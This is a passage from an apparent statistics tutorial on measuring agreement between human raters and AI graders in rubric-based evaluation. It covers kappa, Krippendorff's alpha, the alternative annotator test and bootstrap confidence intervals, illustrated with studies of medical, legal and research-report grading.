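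A vague word in a criterion can cause raters to disagree. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) includes the criterion that a traditional Kasavu saree must not have "heavy embellishment". Two raters agreed on it for only 58% of images, because each had to decide what counted as heavy. Different knowledge may also have contributed, since only one of them had run workshops with the community that helped to create the rubric.

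### Strict raters

If every rater scored the same documents, a strict rater will have a low average total. With a pool of raters, a low average may instead mean that the rater received weaker documents. The many-facet Rasch model separates the two, provided that the raters' documents overlap enough to connect their scores. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses this version for scores of summaries:

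log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ

P is the probability of a score, θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the rater's severity, and δ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion. τ is the difficulty of moving from score c to the next score up. A yes/no item has only one such step, so we can set τ to zero.

Suppose a document has quality 2 and an item has difficulty 0. A rater with severity 0 passes the document with odds of e² to 1, or 88% of the time, while a rater with severity 1 passes it 73% of the time. On an item with difficulty 2, these rates fall to 50% and 27%, so the same difference in severity produces more disagreements on the harder item.

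The model gives each rater a single severity for all items and documents. That is often too simple, since a rater may be strict only about missing sources. *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains that when the model fits badly, researchers in the Rasch tradition leave it unchanged and treat the poor fit as information about the items, the raters or the quality they are trying to measure.

### One strict examiner and a gap in the rules

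A study of the Thai bar examination shows why a low average doesn't settle whether the rater is the problem. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) asked three trained examiners, A, B and C, to score 15 essay answers from 0 to 10. People wrote 12 and Claude 4.6 Opus wrote three, so the study is mainly evidence about how experts judge human writing.

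Krippendorff's alpha was 0.75 for the ten answers to two of the questions but −0.34 for the five answers to the third, about the authority of company directors. Alpha is negative when scores for the same answer differ more, on average, than scores drawn at random from the whole set. The overall alpha was 0.36, which on its own would suggest that the examiners were inconsistent in general.

Three answers to that question produced most of the conflict:

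| Answers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| C2 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| C3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 |
| Average of the other 12 | 5.50 | 6.25 | 6.08 |

All three answers reached the correct conclusion, but according to Akarajaradwong and colleagues, they didn't name the section of law that is decisive in the model answer. The grading rules give 0 to 1 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but don't specify which range applies when a decisive citation is missing. Rater A treated the omission as fatal, while Raters B and C treated it as minor.

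Leaving out one examiner at a time seems to identify A as the problem. The next table gives alpha for all three examiners and for each pair, with and without the three contested answers. (The pairs in the last column are new calculations from the published scores.)

| Examiners | All 15 answers | Without C1 to C3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| B and C | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| A and C | 0.22 | 0.71 |
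| A and B | 0.33 | 0.74 |

Dropping A raises alpha from 0.36 to 0.76, but alpha also rises in almost any comparison that excludes the three contested answers. On the other 12, A agrees with each colleague nearly as well as they agree with each other. A scores those 12 an average of only 0.7 points lower than B and C do, compared with 5.6 points on the contested three, so a single severity figure would describe A badly. Replacing A would hide the gap in the rules. Leaving out one answer at a time would not reveal the cause, because alpha stays between 0.23 and 0.49.

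The evidence has limits. With 15 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the overall alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. Removing the answers with the largest conflicts would also raise alpha in any data set. The explanation depends on those answers sharing the same fault, which the examiners' comments only partly support. Examiner A identifies the missing section in C1 but objects that C2 "reaches the right conclusion by a wrong route". A better test would be to give the examiners new answers with the same omission and see whether they disagree in the same way.

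### Difficult documents

HealthBench, a collection of AI answers to medical questions with physicians' verdicts, is large enough to compare items, raters and documents. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 yes/no verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one rubric item applied to one answer, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Borgohain and Mariathas divided the variance in the verdicts into three parts:

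| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Rubric item | 15.8% |
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

The physicians were about equally lenient. Their 2.4% corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points in pass rates, and removing the verdicts of seven unusual physicians lowered disagreement by only 0.06 points.

Physicians may still differ in ways that their average leniency doesn't show. One could be strict about missing warnings and lenient about unclear advice, while another does the opposite. Borgohain and Mariathas include such differences in the remaining 81.8%, along with the inconsistency of a physician who would judge the same case differently on another day. No physician scored the same case twice, so the data can't separate these two sources.

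The 81.8% also includes real differences between answers that the physicians agreed on. We can use the disagreement rate to roughly separate these from disagreement about particular cases. If we code the verdicts as 0 and 1, a conflicting pair has a variance of 0.5 and a matching pair has a variance of 0. A disagreement rate of 22.5% therefore corresponds to a variance of about 0.11, or 62% of the total of 0.18. After subtracting the physicians' 2.4%, disagreement about particular cases makes up about 60% of the total variance. Differences between answers make up the rest of the 81.8%, or about 22% of the total.

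Based on these shares, kappa pooled across all items is roughly 1 − 0.62 = 0.38, but it falls to about 0.22/0.84 = 0.26 if we remove the 15.8% that comes from some items being easier than others.

Rewriting the items with the most disagreement would probably not help much here. Differences between items explained 15.8% of the variance in the verdicts, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. Disagreement seems to depend more on how a particular item applies to a particular answer. For example, a physician might find "advises seeking emergency care" easy to judge for most answers, but hard to judge for one that recommends seeing a doctor "soon".

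#### Middling answers

Physicians disagreed most about answers of middling quality. The disagreement rate was 38.5% for answers that passed less than half the time and 1.9% for answers that passed more than 94% of the time.

Part of this pattern is automatic, because the same verdicts determine both the pass rate and the disagreement rate. Even independent verdicts rarely conflict when nearly all of them are passes. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore estimated each answer's quality without using the case in question. Quality still explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement, down from 8%.

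Comparisons between whole reports follow the same pattern. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked research reports from six AI systems. Two experts agreed on 73.1% of comparisons between the best and worst systems but on only 55.3% of those between the top two. A high conflict rate on a middling document therefore doesn't mean its raters were careless.

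#### Missing information

Some medical questions lack information that a doctor would need, while others have no settled answer even with all the facts. A separate group of physicians had labelled many of the HealthBench questions accordingly:

| Type of question | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

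Real medical uncertainty made almost no difference to how much the physicians disagreed. Perhaps physicians can agree that an answer should admit uncertainty even if they can't agree on the best treatment. But when the question omits the patient's age or symptoms, each physician may imagine a different patient and judge the answer for that patient.

This suggests that researchers can reduce some disagreement by writing more complete questions, without changing the rubric. But the labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and the questions may differ in other ways, including which rubric items apply to them. A stronger test would be to add the missing details to a random half of the incomplete questions and compare disagreement between the halves.

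### How close the rater's expertise is

Raters with relevant degrees can still know very different amounts about a particular report's topic. Hwang and colleagues compared two levels of expertise. In the near-expert condition, computer scientists judged reports on 20 existing questions close to their field. In the deep-expert condition, experts judged reports on 25 questions they had written about topics they knew intimately.

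Hwang and colleagues measured how often the experts agreed with an AI grader on which of two reports was better or whether they were tied. Agreement on relevance rose from 43.3% for near-experts to 54.7% for deep experts. Agreement on whether citations fully supported the claims fell from 63.3% to 53.3%, perhaps because people who know the literature expect stronger support.

Neither change is firmly established. With 60 and 75 comparisons, the standard error of each difference is at least 8 percentage points. The questions and one of the systems also differed between the conditions. The direction was more consistent for Kendall correlation with the grader, which was lower for deep experts on all four measures. These figures don't show whether deep experts agree more or less with *each other*.

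In a follow-up, the experts reviewed 151 passages where they and the grader had disagreed about relevance, usually with the grader's reasons in view. They could keep their verdict, switch to the grader's, or call the difference subjective. In both conditions they kept their verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts switched more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. The grader's reasons may have influenced some experts to switch, just as GPT-4's suggestions changed the labels that online workers chose.

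### Repairing an item or reporting the difference

Before rewriting an item, researchers should ask the raters who disagreed which passage they based their verdicts on. Suppose two raters disagree on "the report states its sample size". If one rater overlooked a number in a footnote, the item is fine. If both saw that the report gives the sample size for only two of its three surveys, the item needs a rule for partial information.

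The rule should reflect what the rubric is meant to measure. A limit on how much of a saree embroidery may cover would probably produce better agreement than the wording "heavy embellishment". But it could fail sarees that the community considers appropriate, and the raters would then agree on the wrong verdict.

The Thai examination authorities face a harder choice between capping the score at 2 when an answer omits a decisive citation and deducting a point or two. Either rule would probably improve agreement, so we can't use agreement to choose between them. The choice depends on whether lawyers should be able to name the section or only apply its principle. B wrote the model answer that treats the section as decisive, yet still gave the three answers 6 or 7. That is a reason to favour the smaller deduction, but A's interpretation also fits the published rules.

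Until someone decides between the two interpretations, averaging the scores hides the disagreement. The three answers would receive 5.3, 5.0 and 4.8, in or just below the range of 5 to 6 for "acceptable" reasoning, although only one of the nine scores, B's 6 for C3, is in that range. Taking the majority view would discard A's interpretation without showing that it was wrong. (Most of the 26 AI graders in the study also scored closer to B and C.) Reporting the scores under both interpretations would be more informative, especially since the gap of about six points is large compared with the 15 that candidates need to pass three questions.

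Some differences will remain even with clear rules, because experts value different things. In Hwang and colleagues' study, one expert's overall preferences most closely followed their scores for relevance and coverage, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. Both are reasonable ways to choose a report. Training the experts to use the same weights would make them agree, but it would remove a difference that readers may share. Separate scores for relevance, coverage and citations would let readers apply their own weights.

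If researchers rewrite an item, they should test it with new raters on new documents. The original raters have discussed the difficult cases, so they may agree about them even if the new wording is no clearer.

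## Treating an AI grader as one of the raters

An AI grader's verdicts can go in the same spreadsheet as R1's and R2's, and the same statistics apply to them. But researchers use "agreement" for three different comparisons: an AI grader with itself on repeated runs, with other AI graders, and with people. Only the comparison with people can show whether the grader could replace a person, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other.

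An AI grader that marks every item "met" in every document will repeat its verdicts perfectly and agree perfectly with any other grader that does the same. It will also match R1 on 83 of the 120 items in the invented data (69%), close to the 72.5% agreement between R1 and R2. But its kappa with R1 is 0, and its scores are useless because every document gets the same one.

### Agreement with itself

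Researchers measure an AI grader's repeatability by running it on the same documents several times. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) studied 21 AI graders that chose the better of two chatbot responses, and ran most of them three to five times on each pair. They turned off caching, which can make repeatability look perfect by returning a stored answer. They also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to 0. A repeatability figure applies only to the settings used to measure it, because earlier studies cited in the paper found that graders repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

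Norman and colleagues also showed each pair in both orders. A sound verdict shouldn't depend on which response comes first, but some did. These results are for MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations that people have compared in pairs:

| AI grader | Repeatability (Krippendorff's alpha) | Verdicts that changed with the order |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% |
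| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.888 | 18.1% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable grader in the study, yet nearly one in five of its verdicts depended on presentation order. A grader that favours one position will favour it on every run, so repeated runs can't reveal the bias. But high repeatability doesn't imply bias, as Gemini 3.1 Pro shows.

Norman and colleagues also report position bias, which they define as the distance between 50% and the share of wins for one position. It was 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. (These values are about twice as large as the order changes in the table allow if every verdict names a winner, so ties or a different sample may have affected them.)

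A grader that scores one report at a time can't favour a report for being shown first or second. Researchers can still run a similar test by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the rubric items, and counting how many verdicts change.

Checking repeatability catches only the errors that an AI grader makes inconsistently. If the grader gives conflicting verdicts on the same item for the same document, at least one is wrong, but it could also give the same wrong verdict every time.

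### AI graders agreeing with each other

Two AI graders can agree closely and still differ from people, as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o did in the Gap experiment.

The Thai bar examination study found a less obvious problem. Its three examiners had disagreed about three answers that reached the right conclusion without naming the decisive section of law. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 26 AI graders the same questions, grading rules, model answers and candidates' answers as the examiners. The graders' average scores on the three contested answers were mostly high:

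| Average score out of 10 | AI graders | Examiners |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | 1 | A (1.3) |
| Between 3 and 5 | 3 | None |
| 5 or more | 22 | B (6.7) and C (7.2) |

The exception, GPT-5.4 Nano, graded two of the answers as severely as Examiner A did but gave the third a 5.5. No AI grader consistently scored all three as Examiner A did.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined three of the graders in more detail: Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. Krippendorff's alpha for these three was 0.77 across all 15 answers, compared with 0.36 for the examiners. The AI graders had higher agreement overall because they didn't split on the question that divided the examiners. On the ten answers to the other two questions, alpha was 0.75 for both groups. The AI graders' agreement doesn't show that their grading accounted for every reasonable interpretation of the rules, and adding more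 graders like them would not have revealed A's interpretation.

It is less clear that the 22 graders shared B and C's interpretation. B and C gave the contested answers between 6 and 8, and only 16 of the graders had averages in that range. Seven of the nine scores from the three main graders were 5.5 or 6, which the rules reserve for "acceptable" reasoning, not "good". A grader that avoids extreme scores would also score closer to B and C than to A. The evidence comes from only three answers to one question.

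Choosing a grader for its agreement with the average expert can make this problem worse. The examiners' average for the three answers was 5.1. A grader that scored exactly like B would be 1.6 points from that average, and one that scored exactly like A would be 3.7 points away. Choosing this way would therefore favour the majority view even if A were right.

### How well people agree with each other

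People make mistakes, so even a perfect grader won't always agree with them. Suppose two people each give the correct yes/no verdict 90% of the time and their errors are independent. They will agree with each other on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items. A grader that is always right will agree with each person on 90%, and one that is right 80% of the time will agree on 74%. In this case, the grader's agreement with a person should be compared with 82%, not 100%. The same applies to macro F1, which Sharma and colleagues used to compare AI graders with experts on RESEARCHRUBRICS. A macro F1 of 0.76 is hard to judge without knowing the macro F1 between two experts.

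*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 AI graders with three experts. The graders and experts scored 1,994 answers to questions by comparing them with reference answers. The first test required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average score, and 36 graders passed. The second test compared each grader's average kappa with the experts to the experts' average kappa with each other, which was 0.801. Only 27 of the 36 also passed this test. A grader that is consistently too harsh or too lenient can pass the first test and fail the second.

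They call four of the 27 graders "super-consistent", with kappas between 0.804 and 0.813, barely above the experts' 0.801. They suggest that these graders may be unusually reliable or may be oversimplifying the task, but a difference this small needs no special explanation. As the example with 90% accuracy shows, a grader that makes fewer mistakes than people will agree with them more than they agree with each other.

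The choice of human raters also matters. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) measured AI graders' errors against expert grades for essays, biology answers and attempts to make chatbots misbehave. In several cases, the best method was at least as accurate as a small group of non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. This is a good argument for replacing non-experts with AI graders, but it doesn't show that AI graders match a second expert. Dev and colleagues encourage benchmark developers to check their graders against experts in the relevant field.

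### The gap between exact match and kappa

Norman and colleagues' main finding is that raw agreement makes AI graders look much better than kappa does. On 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, the 21 graders matched people's preferences 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Each grader's kappa was 34 to 41 percentage points below its raw agreement, a gap that Norman and colleagues attribute to chance agreement.

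However, the two figures don't seem to cover the same comparisons. Norman and colleagues calculate exact match only for pairs in which people preferred one response, while kappa appears to include pairs they judged tied. If both figures covered the same pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match of 0.849 and kappa of 0.511 would imply chance agreement of 69%. Norman and colleagues put chance agreement at about one third, because MT-Bench has three fairly balanced labels. At that level, an exact match of 0.849 would give a kappa of 0.77.

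An invented example shows how leaving out ties can produce such a gap. Suppose people prefer the first response in 40 pairs, prefer the second in 40 and call 20 tied. An AI grader never answers "tie", chooses each response 50 times, and matches people on 68 of the 80 pairs with a winner. Its exact match without ties is 85%, but its agreement on all 100 pairs is 68%. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 40%, so

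kappa = (0.68 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.47

The gap is 38 percentage points, about the average in the study. Restoring the ties accounts for 17 of those points, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 21.

The human baseline for MT-Bench supports the same conclusion. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports that experts agreed with each other on 66% of a sample of MT-Bench comparisons, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49. The gap between raw agreement and kappa is only 17 points, and the implied chance agreement is 33%, as expected for three balanced labels.

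The comparison also makes the AI graders' kappas look better. A kappa of 0.51 seems mediocre on its own, but it is about as high as the experts' kappa with each other. (The match is approximate because the experts' figure comes from only 120 comparisons.)

Norman and colleagues also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement and so widen the gap. The formula for kappa gives the opposite result. Chance agreement is 33% for three equally common labels but 66% if both raters use them 80%, 10% and 10% of the time. The gap is

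agreement − kappa = chance × (1 − agreement) / (1 − chance)

With 85% agreement, the gap is 7.5 points for three balanced labels, 15 for two balanced labels, and 29 for the 80/10/10 split, so balanced labels make it smaller. RewardBench has two balanced labels and fits the formula well. The graders' average exact match there was 91%, which predicts a gap of 9 points, and the actual average gap was about 10.

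Norman and colleagues' advice to report kappa alongside exact match is sound. But their kappa of 0.48 for a grader with "85% agreement" doesn't give a general rule for converting agreement to kappa, because it depends on how the calculation handles ties in MT-Bench.

The study also shows that a grader's agreement on one task is a poor guide to its agreement on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 graders on MT-Bench, where the labels are people's preferences. It came 20th on JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct.

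### Checking graders on human and machine reports

The choice of statistic and of documents can affect whether an AI grader passes, as a study of crisis reporting illustrates. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 121 professional situation reports, which aid organisations use to coordinate their response to a disaster, with 261 that language models had written from social media posts. AI graders marked each of 15 kinds of information, such as casualties, food needs and funding, as "absent", "partial" or "present" in each report.

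To check the graders, Kumar scored 100 items from reports on Cyclone Idai without seeing the AI verdicts. Each item was one kind of information in one report, and half of the items came from professional reports and half from machine-written ones. The project plan, written before this scoring, required "agreement" of at least 0.7 but did not name a statistic. Kumar's scoring code applied the rule to raw agreement, while some of the project notes applied it to kappa, so Kumar reports both:

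| AI grader | Items compared | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Linear weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100 | 0.790 | 0.592 | 0.627 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 99 | 0.828 | 0.617 | 0.668 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 90 | 0.856 | 0.681 | 0.715 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 0.910 | 0.799 | 0.806 |

All four graders passed on raw agreement, two passed on weighted kappa, and only Gemini passed on Cohen's kappa. Raw agreement was far too easy a test. Kumar marked 72 of the 100 items "present", so a grader that always answered "present" would have passed with 0.72. Qwen's figures leave out ten items for which it gave no usable verdict, and those items could have been harder than average.

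Kumar also calculated kappa separately for the two kinds of report. Gemini's kappa was 0.861 on professional reports and 0.730 on machine-written ones, while Luna's fell from 0.762 to 0.470. A change in the mix of verdicts probably doesn't explain the drop, since Gemini's figures imply almost the same chance agreement for both kinds of report (57% and 56%). But with only about 50 items of each kind, the standard error of Luna's drop is roughly 0.17, so part of it could be sampling error.

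If the drop is real, it affects the study's main comparison, because a grader that is less accurate on machine-written reports may favour one type of report over the other. On the Idai reports, Gemini gave the best machine-written group an average of 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Luna scored the professional reports higher, at 0.845 against 0.819. Good agreement on professional reports would not have shown which grader to trust on the machine-written ones.

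Kumar was the only person who scored the items, so the study has no baseline for agreement between people. Kumar had also approved the list of 15 kinds of information, and acknowledges that agreement with independent practitioners might be lower. Gemini's kappa of 0.799 shows that it applied the categories much as Kumar did, but not how closely two aid workers would have agreed.

### The alternative annotator test

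Calderon and colleagues designed a test to decide whether an AI grader can replace a human rater. At least three people and the AI grader score the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them. The test then works as follows:

1. Leave out one person. On each item, check whether the AI grader or the left-out person is closer to the remaining people. For yes/no verdicts, "closer" means matching more of them.
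2. Calculate the share of items on which the AI grader is at least as close as the left-out person, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the grader. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether the grader's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects the lower cost of AI grading. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts.
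4. Repeat this for each person, correcting for the number of tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose that on 100 items the AI grader is closer on 12, the left-out person is closer on 18, and they are equally close on 70. Counting ties for both, the grader's share is 82% and the person's is 88%. With the expert allowance of 0.2, the grader passes the comparison with this person (p = 0.006, before the correction). With an allowance of 0.15, it narrowly fails (p = 0.052). A grader that is somewhat worse than people can therefore pass, depending on how much accuracy the researchers will trade for lower cost.

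The invented data set couldn't support this test, because leaving out R1 would leave only R2 to compare with.

Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten data sets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now old. With a simple prompt, none of the models passed on MT-Bench. In the data set of skin lesion images, the models passed for features involving colour but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A grader that passes on a whole rubric may therefore still be unsuitable for some of its items.

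The test needs the same people to score all the items, which large projects often can't arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version without this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human scores for each, then replaces one of the three with the AI grader's score. The grader passes only if the results show, at the 5% significance level, that the replacement increases disagreement (1 minus Krippendorff's alpha) by less than 10%. For example, if alpha is 0.60 among people, the results must rule out a fall to 0.56 or lower with the AI grader included. A grader can therefore fail because the results are too uncertain, even if it didn't lower agreement in the sample.

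Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 data sets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). When each model used its best prompt, they passed in 95 (47%), although choosing the best of several prompts makes passing easier. One data set of images had known correct labels. On that data set, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

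Passing or failing the test means little when people barely agree. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a grader answering at random could pass when alpha among people was below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. A grader could also pass by agreeing with the larger of two groups with different views, as most of the AI graders may have done with the Thai answers. If researchers know which group each person belongs to, they can run the test separately for each group.

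### Several measures together

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a German law benchmark, combines the alternative annotator test with five other measures: Spearman correlation, Pearson correlation, mean absolute error, Cohen's kappa and the ICC. Its AI grader, GPT-5.4-mini, scores written solutions to legal cases out of 100. Nagl and colleagues checked the grader on 45 solutions: 15 written by people alone, 15 by people with AI help and 15 by language models. Three reviewers from a pool of five scored each solution without knowing who or what had written it.

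| Measure | What it shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Whether the grader's scores rise and fall with the reviewers' average | 0.76 |
| Mean absolute error | How far the grader is from the reviewers' average | 10.8 points |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement on whether a solution passes | 0.60 |
| ICC, average of the reviewers | How reliable the human scores are | 0.84 |
| Alternative annotator test, human-written solutions | Share of reviewers the grader beats | 0.60 |

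The AI grader's scores differed from the reviewers' mean score by an average of 10.8 points. The reviewers' own scores also varied widely, with the highest and lowest of the three scores for a solution 23.9 points apart on average. If their scores are roughly normally distributed, a fourth reviewer would differ from the mean of the other three by about 13 points on average. By this estimate, the AI grader was slightly closer to the reviewers' mean than another reviewer would have been.

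The alternative annotator test was less conclusive. On solutions that people had written, alone or with AI help, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each beat three of the five reviewers, which is enough to pass. Four other AI graders failed. But each reviewer had scored only 7 to 21 of the solutions, and the recommended number is 50 to 100. The 95% confidence interval for the share of reviewers that GPT-5.4-mini beat runs from 0.15 to 0.95, and Nagl and colleagues describe the result as promising rather than established.

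They also ran a version that uses each case author's score as the standard, with an allowance of 0.2. A larger allowance makes the test easier to pass, although they call this one stricter. GPT-5.4-mini again scored 0.60 on the human-written solutions but 0.00 on the AI-written ones.

The smaller sample may explain part of that fall. With 15 AI-written solutions and three reviews of each, the five reviewers scored an average of nine solutions each, and a test on nine solutions will rarely be significant even for a good grader. But the grader's correlation with the reviewers was lower on AI-written solutions, at 0.64 compared with 0.76, and a small sample doesn't systematically lower a correlation. Together, this lower correlation and Luna's results on situation reports are a good reason to check an AI grader on the kind of document it will score. For a research group that grades AI-written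 reports, that means having at least three people score 50 to 100 items from such reports.

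## How certain the figure is, whether it is high enough, and what to report

R1 and R2's kappa of 0.36 comes from six reports, and six other reports by the same model would have given a different figure. A 95% confidence interval indicates how different it might be. Its width depends on whether we treat the evidence as 120 pairs of verdicts or as six documents.

### Why the number of documents limits certainty

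The usual formula for kappa's confidence interval assumes that every pair of verdicts is independent. For R1 and R2 it gives 0.17 to 0.55. This is too narrow, because verdicts on the same document tend to be correlated. A lenient rater and a strict one can disagree on item after item when a report is vaguely worded, while both will fail a truncated report on nearly everything. In the invented data, agreement ranges from 55% on D1 to 95% on D6.

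We can estimate how many independent pairs would be worth as much as the related ones:

effective number of pairs = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of pairs, m is the number of pairs per document, and ρ is the correlation between agreement on any two items of the same document. For R1 and R2, ρ is about 0.04, so their 120 pairs give about as much information as 120/(1 + 19 × 0.04) = 68 independent pairs.

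Even a small ρ matters when each document has hundreds of items. For DRBench Pro, Huang and colleagues collected two independent verdicts on each of 3,695 items, which came from 12 reports with about 308 items each. Kappa was 0.841 before a third person settled the conflicts, and they give no interval for it. If chance agreement was about 50%, the margin of error would be ±0.02 with independent pairs and ±0.06 with a ρ of 0.04. At that ρ, the 3,695 pairs would carry about as much information as 280 independent ones.

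The real ρ is unknown, but there is a reason to expect some correlation. Each item tests one link in a chain of Wikipedia topics. For a report on the history of roguelike video games, one item is whether the report explains that death is permanent in the game *Rogue*, and another is whether it explains how players copy saved games to get around this. If a report never mentions permanent death, both raters will easily fail it on both items.

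A kappa of 0.841 is high even with the wider margin. Adding items would do little to narrow that margin, because doubling the items per report would raise the effective number of pairs only from about 280 to 290. Doubling the number of reports would raise it to about 560.

Huang and colleagues also compared three AI graders with the settled human verdicts by calculating macro F1 for each report and averaging the 12 results. A confidence interval would be easy to add because it needs only the spread of those 12 values. Without one, readers can't tell whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.893, really matched the human verdicts better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 0.865.

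### Resampling whole documents

The bootstrap estimates an interval by imitating the selection of new documents. For R1 and R2, it works as follows:

1. Draw six documents at random from D1 to D6, putting each one back before the next draw. Some documents will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all 20 pairs of verdicts for each document drawn. If D2 appears twice, count its verdicts twice.
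3. Calculate kappa for the resulting 120 pairs.
4. Repeat these steps several thousand times.
5. Sort the kappas and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range of the rest is the 95% interval.

The second step keeps each document's verdicts together, so the interval reflects how much documents differ. For R1 and R2's kappa it runs from −0.05 to 0.65, almost twice the width of the interval from the usual formula. (The Thai examiners' interval was similarly wide.)

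Most of the interval's width comes from D6. About a third of all draws leave D6 out. One such draw, made up of D1, D1, D2, D3, D4 and D5, has a kappa of −0.02, while a draw of D2, D3, D5 and three copies of D6 has a kappa of 0.68. The interval therefore mostly shows how kappa changes with the share of failed reports.

With so few documents, the bootstrap is itself unreliable. It can only resample the documents it has, so if none of them is a failed report, the interval won't reflect how much one could change kappa. The bootstrap also tends to make intervals too narrow. This can be checked for percent agreement, because it is the average of the six documents' figures and the standard interval for an average, based on the t distribution, allows for the small sample. That interval runs from 58.5% to 86.5%, while the bootstrap interval runs from 63% to 82.5%, which is about 30% narrower. If the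 documents' figures are normally distributed, the bootstrap interval would be about 18% too narrow with ten documents and 6% with 30.

Bootstrapping a Spearman correlation adds another difficulty, since repeated copies of a document create ties that the original ranking didn't have. For small sets, it is best to label the bootstrap interval as rough and show how the result changes when each document is left out in turn.

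About 30 documents would be enough to estimate percent agreement to within five points, if they varied as much as D1 to D6. They should also include enough items scored "not met". Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's recommendation that each category be common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. All six documents would produce about 12 chance agreements on "not met", but D1 to D5 would produce only four.

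These intervals describe how much R1 and R2 might agree on other documents. They don't account for the choice of raters, and a different pair could agree much more or much less.

### Significance with six documents

R1 and R2's Spearman correlation of 0.43 could easily be due to chance. With six documents, two unrelated rankings produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, 42% of the time. To meet the usual 5% threshold, the correlation would have to be at least 0.886 in either direction. If R1's order is fixed, R2 could put the documents in 720 different orders, of which 12 give a correlation of 0.886 or higher and 12 give −0.886 or lower, for a total of 3.3%. The next possible value, 0.829, misses the threshold because chance produces a correlation at least that strong 5.8% of the time.

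Six documents therefore need a correlation of about 0.89 to reach significance at the 5% level. Five need a perfect correlation, and with four even that isn't enough. Larger sets need much less:

| Documents | Correlation needed for significance | Approximate 95% interval if the correlation is 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.89 | −0.07 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.32 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.54 to 0.92 |
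| 50 | 0.28 | 0.67 to 0.88 |

The last column is more useful than the middle one. A significant correlation is only evidence that the two rankings are related, which is a very low standard for trained raters using the same rubric. With 50 documents, a correlation of 0.28 is significant but too weak to rely on. Artstein and Poesio make the same point about kappa and recommend confidence intervals instead of tests against chance.

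Several small sets can together provide good evidence. Huang and colleagues asked three experts to rate six reports on each of 12 research questions. For each question, they calculated the Spearman correlation between their coverage scores and the experts' average ratings. The 12 correlations averaged 0.83. A correlation of 0.83 on one question would not be significant. But if the two rankings were unrelated, the average of 12 correlations would have a standard error of about 0.13, so chance can't explain an average of 0.83.

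### Averaging several raters

If the scores from one rater aren't reliable enough, researchers can average several. Averaging k raters divides the error variance by k, provided that their errors are independent. Putting σ²ₑ/k in place of σ²ₑ in the reliability formula gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rater. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, report both figures for three university students of Korean language and literature. The three read 30 Korean essays, six by school students and 24 by language models, and scored each out of 100 on 16 criteria. The first two columns of figures are absolute-agreement ICCs, and the last applies the formula in reverse:

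| Score | One reader | Average of three | Readers needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
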